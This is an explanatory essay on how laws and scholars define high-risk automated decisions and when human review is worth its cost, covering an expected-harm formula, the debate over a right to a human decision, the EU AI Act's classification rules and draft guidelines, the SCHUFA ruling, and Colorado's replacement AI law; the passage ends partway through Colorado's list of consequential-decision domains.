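# Why "high-risk decision" means different things in different settings, and why one rule for human oversight is hard to write

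## What makes a decision high-risk, and when human review is worth its cost

In the law and policy of automated systems, a high-risk decision is one that a rule singles out for extra safeguards because of what the decision can do to people. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines the system's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Legislators, regulators and companies call such decisions "high-risk", "consequential", "significant" or "high-impact", and they disagree about which decisions qualify. Some define the category by use, so that it includes all hiring or lending software, while others define it by capability, meaning what a system is able to do, whatever its use. Both approaches rest on much the same considerations, which three examples illustrate: a bank's software refuses a loan, a hospital's software raises a patient's dose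 of a blood thinner, and a warship's defence system fires at an incoming missile.

### What classifications weigh

A decision's risk depends first on how severe an error would be and how likely it is. A wrong refusal may leave an applicant without a car or delay the opening of a shop by a year. A wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed. A warship that fires by mistake can bring down an airliner, and one that fails to fire can be sunk. For a given kind of decision, severity stays roughly constant from year to year, but likelihood depends on the software, and a new version can halve it overnight.

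Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo a decision's effects, and how much money and effort that takes. The bank can withdraw its refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. The effects of a dosing error may wear off in a day or be permanent, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

The number of people affected can change the ranking. One refused loan is the mildest of the three events, but the same model may screen hundreds of thousands of applicants, and a flaw in it repeats across all of them. The time available varies even more, from days for the loan to minutes or hours for the dose and seconds for the missile.

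Finally, it matters how much the machine decides. Software might send out the refusal letter itself, or it might produce a score that a loan officer reads alongside the file. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this distinction in 2016, when it held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq reads that ruling as excluding fully automated bail decisions.

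People outside the law weigh similar factors. In the interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants' views on how much explanation an automated decision needs depended on how severe the consequences were, whether the decision was mechanical or subjective, and whether it was the person's only chance, which is a kind of reversibility. They disagreed about which decisions were more worrying. One American participant worried more about an unexplained credit refusal than a failed job interview, while German participants considered errors in law enforcement much more serious than errors in credit.

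There are also standard terms for the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. They assign a human in the loop to high and medium risk, and a human on the loop to low risk. This works tolerably for the loan and the dose but fails for the missile, where the stakes are highest and approval may take longer than the missile's flight. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review can delay urgent decisions, so the level of risk alone cannot determine the form of oversight.

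### Review as a way of avoiding harm

There are two quite different reasons for requiring a person, and they come apart as systems improve. One is expected harm: systems make mistakes, and a reviewer catches some of them. An illustrative formula makes the reasoning explicit. Review pays when

p × r × L > c + d

Here p is the chance that the system's output is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, L the loss if the error goes through, c the cost of the review, and d the loss caused by the delay. L is higher when the harm is more severe or affects more people, and lower when the decision is easy to reverse. Shortage of time raises d, which in the missile example may be as large as the loss of the ship. When the output is only one of several inputs to a decision, fewer of the system's errors lead to wrong decisions, so the effective p is smaller.

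Take some invented numbers. A wrong decision costs 10,000 dollars, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review costs 40 dollars and delay costs nothing. If the system errs in 5% of cases, review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 300 dollars per decision, and it is well worth having. Now the vendor improves the system until it errs in 0.5% of cases. Review saves 30 dollars and costs 40, so it no longer pays. (The break-even error rate is about 0.67%.)

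But organisations tend to trust a better system with bigger decisions. Suppose a mistake in this system's new decisions costs 200,000 dollars. At the same 0.5% error rate, review saves an average of 600 dollars per decision and is again worth its cost. The break-even error rate has dropped to about one in 3,000. A more capable system can therefore make review worthwhile for some decisions and not for others, depending on how people use the improvement.

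The least certain term in the formula is r, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt any confident estimate of r. In the first example, if r falls from 0.6 to 0.08, review only breaks even at an error rate of 5%.

Attempts to make review cheaper can have this effect. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on an Australian public law blog, discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment claims, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee reviews each recommendation and either signs and issues the decision or, if they disagree, revises it, after which the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. The plan greatly reduces c, but it leaves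 little time to read a hearing transcript and makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. The AI may therefore decide nearly everything in practice, even though the referee formally makes each decision.

The formula also ignores the chance that reviewers will turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer overturns one correct output in a hundred, and that each such mistake costs as much as a missed error. In the first case this takes 95 dollars off the 300-dollar benefit, so review is still worthwhile. In the 200,000-dollar case it costs 1,990 dollars per decision, more than three times what review saves. When nearly all outputs are right, a reviewer has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Huq argues this point forcefully, citing studies in which probation officers who overrode statistical risk scores made the predictions less accurate. This is a good argument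 against assuming that a human check is always the cautious choice, but a weaker one against review that someone has measured and found to work.

### Review as something people have a claim to

The other reason is the view that people are entitled to a human decision, at least on some matters, however accurate the machine is. European law already contains a qualified version of this right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

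The philosopher Christine Susienka gives the most direct recent defence of this view in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She thinks that even if an AI system always reached the conclusion human experts would reach, something would be missing when a court used it to send a person to prison for life. The defendant has a claim to "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. Meeting that claim takes a particular person who understands what the sentence means for the defendant's life, endorses it as their own judgment, and communicates it. Software cannot take responsibility for the sentence, even if it produces the same one. She thinks judges lose something too, because people who hand over such decisions stop exercising the capacities that make them responsible agents.

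Susienka is concerned with relationships in which one person already has duties to another, such as a judge to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She treats autonomous weapons separately, partly because there is often no time for a human to take back control. She also doubts that an overseer's signature is enough, because people who can override a system will rarely do so, and signing off on a decision is very different from making it one's own.

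Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from democratic theory. They expect the accuracy argument for human judges to weaken as technology improves, so they rely instead on "role-reversibility", the principle that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror could one day be the defendant but a machine could not, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

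Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. One could argue, for example, that human judges have a reason to be fair because they could be put on trial themselves, and that a machine with no interests of its own might not need such a reason. The reply is less convincing if the value of role-reversibility lies in the relationship between citizens, as Susienka would argue.

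Anyone who defends a general right to a human decision has to answer Huq, who examines four possible grounds for it and finds none sufficient. The grounds are accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the demand that the state act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and wider effects on society. On dignity, he points out that a hurried official who ranks strangers all day can be more humiliating than an impersonal program. He also notes that the state often acts without giving reasons, and that people built their own reasons into the software when they designed it.

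Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it, which seems to support human review. Huq responds that we should judge the whole system rather than the single error. He argues that a right of appeal to a human would also attract undeserving applicants, that the reviewer would have no easy way to tell them from people like Taylor, and that the agency might do more good by spending the money on testing and repairing the software. He would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that accounts for due process, privacy and equality.

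Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision when it is better than a human's.

But Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, which he would keep away from machines. Much of the dispute is therefore about which decisions those are, and the two sides disagree about this. Huq thinks machines could feasibly handle bail and sentencing so far as these rest on prediction. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to treating bail as essentially a forecast of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, because that leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. He thinks accuracy may be all that matters in cancer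 diagnosis, but that using a robot judge for criminal sentencing would sacrifice reciprocity among citizens even if the sentences were less biased.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) does not call for a ban on these grounds, accepting that they do not by themselves show that AI can never properly replace a human judge. The defenders also disagree about medicine, where Susienka holds that doctors owe their patients a human decision. This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because finding a tumour is mostly a question of fact, while deciding with a patient what to do about it is not.

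Huq's case against a general right to a human decision seems strong. Someone refused a loan mostly wants the right answer and a reason for it. The entitlement view is most persuasive when the decision judges a person, as a criminal sentence does, and Huq's own exception leaves some room for it there. Even readers sympathetic to that view may doubt that the right in its present legal form delivers what its defenders want. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the Article 22 right has "failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" in place of a general right to a person in the loop.

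The reviewer's job depends on which of the two reasons applies. If the aim is to avoid harm, the reviewer has to catch errors, and an organisation can reasonably cut back to spot checks once p is low enough. If people have a claim to a human decision, they still have it however low p falls, and a reviewer who approves the machine's decision without thinking has failed them even if the decision was correct.

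### Writing the category down

Someone still has to turn these reasons into a legal category, which can be over-inclusive (covering harmless decisions), under-inclusive (missing harmful ones), or both. For example, a law that required human review of every automated credit decision would cover a $50 increase in a store card's limit but miss the background check that caused Taylor to lose her housing assistance.

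A category that is right at first can also become wrong as a system improves. Suppose a legislature writes its list when the invented system above errs in 5% of cases, and requires review of the 10,000-dollar decisions the system makes at that point. After the system improves, that review costs more than it saves. The list also leaves out the 200,000-dollar decisions, because nobody trusted a machine with them when the legislature wrote it.

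Legal scholars treat this as a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. In an example from Kaplow (1997), *General Characteristics of Rules*, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to determine which those are. A company can check a list before it acts, but the list goes out of date. A standard can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but the company is left unsure whether it has complied until someone rules on the case. Rules generally take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit large numbers of similar decisions, such as those on loan applications.

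People often confuse how precise a law is with whether it is a rule or a standard. Kaplow notes that a standard is subtler than a rule only if the adjudicator takes the time to consider everything relevant, which few can do. A tax code is a set of rules, yet it is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked for a fair tax. Detail is most useful where the harm varies widely from one act to the next, and it need not burden everyone. Kaplow's example is a complicated set of permitted routes for hazardous cargo, which most drivers can ignore and regular hauliers will learn. By the same reasoning, a long list of covered uses and exceptions may suit a vendor that sells one hiring tool to thousands of employers, but it would be little use to a shop that hires twice a year.

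The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on why the category exists. If people have a claim to a human judge at sentencing, a legislature can make that a rule and leave it unchanged for decades, because the claim does not depend on any error rate. But a category based on expected harm needs revision whenever the systems or their uses change. Kaplow describes one way to reduce the trade-off. A vague standard works almost like a rule if everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. A regulator can give companies similar notice by publishing guidance on a broad standard, and it can usually revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

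## The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The European Union defines most of its high-risk category through a list that a company can check before it sells anything. The list is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory page on the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones, mainly about transparency, on another group. It sets no rules for the rest.

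High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) have to manage the systems' risks, make sure they are accurate and, under Article 14, design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have duties too. These duties start to apply in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products. The requirement for human oversight therefore depends on Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

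### Regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law. Annex I lists the laws concerned, which apply to products such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. To count as high-risk, the AI must be a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself, as diagnostic software can be. The product must also be one that requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules before it goes on sale.

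This route takes its judgment of severity from older law. Legislators decided long ago that a faulty lift can kill, so the only new question is what the AI does in the lift. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. The term now covers a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

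Suppose one program decides which lift car answers a call, and another checks that the doorway is clear before the doors close. The door program is a safety component. If the dispatching program can do nothing worse than keep people waiting, it isn't one. But if a software crash in it could make a car move with its doors open, it is a safety component, whatever its maker designed it for.

The amendments also leave out products that need outside assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference that harms nobody. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

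### The eight areas

Article 6(2) deals with software that can harm people without being part of a dangerous product. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a short list of uses, and only those uses count as high-risk. The four under essential services are deciding on public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls and triage. The list therefore covers a model that prices life insurance but not one that prices car insurance.

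The fullest explanation of the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, which spends nearly 150 pages on Annex III alone. One of its examples shows that the same face-matching software could be high-risk in one use and not in another. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is outside the high-risk category, because it only verifies that the passport is theirs. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is doing remote biometric identification, which is high-risk.

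Whether a use counts as high-risk also depends on whom it affects. The credit entry protects natural persons, so it doesn't cover software that assesses companies. The Commission also excludes assessments of a company owner whose personal creditworthiness backs a company loan, because it considers the company the main beneficiary. That reading is neat, but the distinction might mean little to an owner who has pledged the family home.

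These guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also does not appear to have adopted a final version. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still calls them a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised the final text by the end of 2026. The text will need some revision, because the legislature changed the definition of a safety component seven weeks after the draft came out.

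### What the provider intends

On both routes, classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a listed purpose. If a customer later uses the system against the instructions, the Act treats that separately, as misuse.

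This works well for a product with a single use, but less well for a general-purpose assistant that can both draft a birthday message and rank job applicants. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents such a product as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose and the product is high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Under this proposal, a provider would not avoid the high-risk classification by excluding CV sorting in its terms of service if its advertisements show the assistant doing it.

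In this way, a product's capability affects whether it falls into a category that the legislature defined by use. A chatbot that cannot compare two CVs sensibly has no foreseeable use in hiring, so its provider does not need to mention hiring. If a new version does the job well and the provider still does not mention hiring, the product may fall into the category, even though neither the list nor the marketing has changed.

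A provider could object that the Commission is reading the text too broadly. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and defines reasonably foreseeable misuse separately, whereas the draft infers an intention partly from what is foreseeable. The objection has some force, and a court may have to settle it. But on the provider's reading, a company could sell a product for every purpose and stay out of the high-risk category by not naming any of them, which the legislature can hardly have wanted.

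Providers that clearly exclude high-risk uses pass the burden to customers who adopt those uses anyway. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, if an employer buys an assistant whose maker has ruled out hiring in all its materials, and sets it up to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the July amendments, the original maker does not have to hand over technical documentation, provided it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. A small firm could end up with obligations designed for software companies, and without the information it needs to meet them.

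The European Commission says explicitly that adding human review cannot take a system off the list, because review does not change what the system is for. This rule is also sensible, because if promising human review were enough to take a system off the list, providers would escape the legal duty to make review effective by making that promise. The duty would then apply only to systems that nobody reviewed.

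A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into modules. In a hiring pipeline, for example, one module might turn CVs into text, another might extract each applicant's years of experience, and a third might rank the applicants. The text converter is harmless on its own, but the Commission would evaluate the pipeline as one system and classify it as high-risk if the modules' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools. A module falls outside the category only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the assessment of individuals.

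The draft is inconsistent about agents, however. In one passage, the Commission counts their linked actions together only when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. In another, it appears to deny the Act's exemption to any listed system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", regardless of the combined effect on a decision. The narrower version makes more sense. Under the broader one, a document converter would lose its exemption merely because an agent used it.

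### The exemption and its four conditions

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, in particular because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Influence is material if it affects the substance of the decision and therefore its result. Products under Annex I have no such exemption.

The provider only has to show that its system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission rules out any separate assessment of whether the system is risky, but it wants the conditions read narrowly, with material influence in mind. The table gives examples from the draft that meet each condition and examples that do not.

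| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scanning visa files, putting documents in fixed folders, marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing the language of a manager's completed promotion report | Offering a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding completed eligibility checks that depart from an office's usual practice | Proposing outcomes on live cases |
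| Preparing for an assessment | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending how to decide the case |

The condition on patterns is the most permissive. It allows software to prompt an official to reopen a finished decision and change it, for example when a program detects that a teacher has marked one class much more harshly than usual. But the official has to carry out a proper review of both the original evidence and the software's output.

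The condition on improving finished work is stricter than it sounds. The Commission stresses that the legislature chose the word "improve" over "review", so a program may flag errors and contradictions in a caseworker's decision but may not propose a materially different result. This is a little odd, because having a person decide first and a machine check afterwards is one of the more promising ways to avoid automation bias, and the rule discourages using the machine to suggest the right answer.

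A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or likely behaviour. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting which of them will resign within a year is. The person profiled may be someone other than the subject of the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a recruitment tool that looks for departures from past hiring patterns loses the exemption because it profiles the interviewers by evaluating their personal characteristics. Most software that scores or ranks people will also lose the exemption because it profiles them, so the exemption is mainly useful for tools that handle documents.

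Providers assess their own systems against these criteria. Before putting a system on the market, the provider documents the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider then registers the system in a public EU database. No authority has to approve the assessment, but a national market surveillance authority can ask to see it, reclassify the system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

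### Two chatbots in a benefits office

The European Commission gives two examples that test the exemption. In both, an official deciding on an application for benefits asks a chatbot for help. One chatbot gives legal answers tailored to the case, and the official relies on them in granting or refusing care benefits. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the official remains responsible. The other chatbot answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age. It is also on the Annex III list, but the Commission exempts it because it only supplies existing information without evaluating it, and the official must review that information before deciding.

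The two cases differ in whether the software applies the rules to the particular person. This is not quite the difference between law and fact, since a tool that only points officials to relevant legal provisions is also exempt. "The benefit is available from the age of 65" is general information, and "the applicant is 64" is a fact on file. "The applicant does not qualify" is an evaluation, because it applies the rule to the applicant.

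This is a weak test of influence. If the benefit starts at 65 and the chatbot misreads a date of birth, the official will refuse the application just as surely as if the chatbot had got the law wrong. The Commission itself accepts that the decision depends on the factual answers. Many facts that matter for benefits also need some judgment, such as whether two people live together as a couple or how far someone can walk.

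The distinction makes more sense as one about how easily the official can check the software's output. An official can compare an age with a birth certificate in a few seconds. An official who asks a legal question usually doesn't know the answer, and so is unlikely to notice a wrong one. In the earlier formula, the reviewer's chance of catching an error, r, is high for the age and low for the legal advice. Another of the Commission's examples supports this reading. Software that transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant is exempt in so far as the official was present and can check the summary.

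The Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. This exemption looks doubtful, because a summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to omit is hard to distinguish from labelling passages "useful" or "less useful", which the Commission does not accept as a procedural task. The summary is of little use to an official who reads the reports properly, but an official with forty files to finish by Friday will read the summary instead. The system will then influence decisions, even though it was classified on the assumption that it would not. The provider assesses the system before the first sale and may never learn that officials use it this way.

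The list treats fraud detection differently for benefits and for credit. Software that flags sickness benefit claims for investigation is high-risk, even though an official takes over each flagged case, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Catherine Taylor's wrong background check would probably also count as high-risk if a European housing authority had run it. Yet Annex III excludes software that detects financial fraud from its credit entry, and the Commission would apply this exclusion even where a lender also uses the output to judge creditworthiness. The legislature may have had good reasons to encourage banks to look for fraud, but a difference in harm to the applicant cannot be one of them, because a false suspicion of fraud can lose someone a mortgage as easily as a benefit.

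### Consumer credit and margin credit

In the credit examples, the classification depends on how much people need the credit. Software that scores people's payment behaviour and income to support decisions on consumer credit or a mortgage is high-risk, but software that decides whether to extend margin credit, which lets investors borrow against securities they already own, is not. The European Commission concedes that both can determine access to money. It separates them because the credit entry protects access to essential services, meaning those that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. The Commission does not regard borrowing against a share portfolio as essential, and its draft also counts premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel as non-essential.

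The line is sensible if the aim is to stop software from shutting people out of ordinary life. An investor who is refused margin credit misses a chance to buy more shares, while a family refused a mortgage may have nowhere suitable to live. But being accepted can also cause harm. Margin credit magnifies losses, so a system that lends too readily to an inexperienced investor can do more damage than one that refuses. The AI Act's category does not cover this harm, and the investor has to rely on financial regulation.

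The line is less convincing within consumer lending. Raising a credit card limit counts as an essential service, so a system that automatically decides on a 50-euro increase is high-risk. A 5,000-euro travel loan does not count, even if the borrower needs it to visit a dying parent abroad. A rule that sorts loans by type is likely to cover some minor decisions and miss some serious ones.

The problem may be smaller in practice, because the provider has to show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services. A bank that uses one scoring model for mortgages, credit cards and holiday loans has a high-risk system, whatever the customer wants the money for. The exclusion mainly helps specialists, such as brokers with a separate model for margin accounts.

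Pricing leaves a larger gap. The Commission excludes software that only sets the price of credit from the entry, even when it uses a credit score as an input, but includes a single system that both scores and prices. A lender with two separate systems could therefore use a high-risk one to approve an applicant and one not classified as high-risk to set an interest rate the applicant cannot pay. The rule on linked systems might mean the two are classified together, but the Commission does not explain in the draft how the rules interact.

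### SCHUFA and the credit score as a decision

The organisation that calculates a credit score is often not the one that lends the money. The European Commission still treats a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk under the AI Act when other companies use the scores to decide on loans, housing or phone contracts. A similar question had already arisen under data protection law, which gives the applicant more direct rights.

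The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the factors because it regarded the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

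The argument matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers only solely automated decisions. If the lender makes the only decision and one of its employees looks at the file, that decision may not be solely automated. The agency's calculation is fully automated, but on SCHUFA's view it is not a decision. The applicant would then have no protection under Article 22 against either the lender or the agency.

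The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse loans to consumers with poor scores. It also pointed out that, under a narrower reading, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally would not have one to give.

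Such a score is then unlawful unless it is necessary for the contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. Even where an exception applies, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Two banks might buy scores from the same agency. The first refuses every applicant who scores below a cut-off. At the second, loan officers weigh the score against other evidence and depart from it in a third of cases. Under *SCHUFA*, the agency has very likely made a decision about the first bank's applicants, but perhaps not about the second's. Under the AI Act, the scoring system is high-risk at both banks because its provider intended it for lending, which the provider can establish before selling it. The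 agency can learn whether its score is a decision under *SCHUFA* only by finding out how its customers use it, and the Court did not specify how heavily a customer must rely on the score.

Human judgment also has different effects under the two laws. A loan officer's independent judgment can take the second bank's applicants out of Article 22, but it cannot take the scoring system out of Annex III. The data protection rule gives lenders a reason to add a nominal reviewer, although *SCHUFA* makes that less useful where the score has effectively decided the outcome. The AI Act's rule can impose the full set of duties on a tool that its users largely ignore.

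### Disputes over where the line falls

Companies found the high-risk category hard to apply from the start. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the proposed law. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% in its impact assessment. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

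Those figures are out of date because they predate both the final Act and the draft guidelines. The sample was not random, so it is a poor guide to how many of Europe's AI systems are high-risk. But the figures do show that people who had studied the proposal closely could not decide how to classify two in five of the systems. The long list of examples in the draft guidelines should settle many such cases, at least for providers whose product resembles one of the examples.

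Some in industry think the examples classify too many systems as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm's June briefing, warned that the Commission reads the third-party assessment test broadly enough to capture more regulated products than businesses had assumed, and that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The July amendments partly address the complaint about products. The Commission's answer on the exemption is reasonable: exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights should be read narrowly. Its examples are also less strict than this principle, as the medical summaries show.

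Industry's other complaint is about timing. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were glad of the postponement. Their relief was reasonable, because companies were waiting for the technical standards that would explain how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026. Late standards are a reason to delay the duties, but they have little bearing on whether a hiring tool belongs on the list.

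Rights groups have mostly worried about the exemption. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, urged legislators to remove it, arguing that companies should not decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. The legislature kept the exemption, with the bar on profiling and the duty to register as safeguards. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop registration for exempted systems, but the European Union kept a simplified form of it in the July 2026 law, on the ground that it remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

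According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the wider May 2026 deal behind that law for weakening key protections, while the industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

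The rights groups' concern about self-assessment seems justified, though less for the systems they probably had in mind. A provider of a hiring or credit model that scores individuals will struggle to deny that it profiles people, and an authority can check this fairly easily from the product's marketing. Tools that summarise, translate and transcribe are harder cases. A provider can honestly classify such a tool as preparatory in its first year, when officials distrust it and check the original documents. If later versions make fewer mistakes, officials will have good reason to stop checking, and the summary may become most of what they know about a case. The tool's material influence will then have grown even though its stated intended purpose is the same. The provider's file would still look correct, so a market surveillance authority would have to visit the benefits office and watch people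 work to detect the change.

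## Colorado and California: the same tool under two definitions

In Colorado, a system's legal status depends on how much its output counts in an actual decision, regardless of the developer's stated purpose. California's new rules also depend on the roles of people and software in a decision, but they cover far fewer systems. Both apply from 1 January 2027, so if an employer recruits in Denver and Los Angeles, its hiring software may be covered in one city but not the other.

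### How Colorado replaced its "high-risk" law

Colorado began with a law closer to Europe's. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state. It dealt with discrimination by "high-risk" systems and, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), required the companies that developed and deployed them to use reasonable care. The law never took effect. The state postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes An Updated Framework* (2026) records that a state work group proposed a new framework in March 2026 with strong support from Polis. The AI company xAI sued over the old law in April, and Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

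The new law is much lighter. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists what it leaves out, including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people when software influences a decision about them and, if the decision goes against them, to explain it and offer a review. Business groups still found the law too broad. In July, CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) warned that the bill's ambiguities could discourage innovation and disrupt routine commercial and employment operations.

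The best argument against the repeal is that the new law leaves individuals to find errors that only someone looking at the whole system could see. Suppose a hiring model marks down everyone who took two years off work to care for a relative. Each rejected carer can learn that software scored them and ask for a review, but none of them can see the pattern. An impact assessment might have found the pattern before the employer rejected anyone. Huq, who would rather spend money on testing software than on appeals, might well say that Colorado dropped the better of the two safeguards.

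Defenders of the new law can reply that discrimination is still illegal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides liability under existing anti-discrimination law between developers and deployers according to fault, and generally voids contract clauses that shift damages from one to the other. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to test their systems, but it is a weaker reason than a legal duty to test, because someone must first suspect discrimination and sue.

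### What counts as a consequential decision

The bill defines "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) very broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Calculators, spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets do not count. The bill's duties apply when a company uses ADMT to "materially influence" a "consequential decision".

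A decision is consequential if it concerns someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for something in one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits

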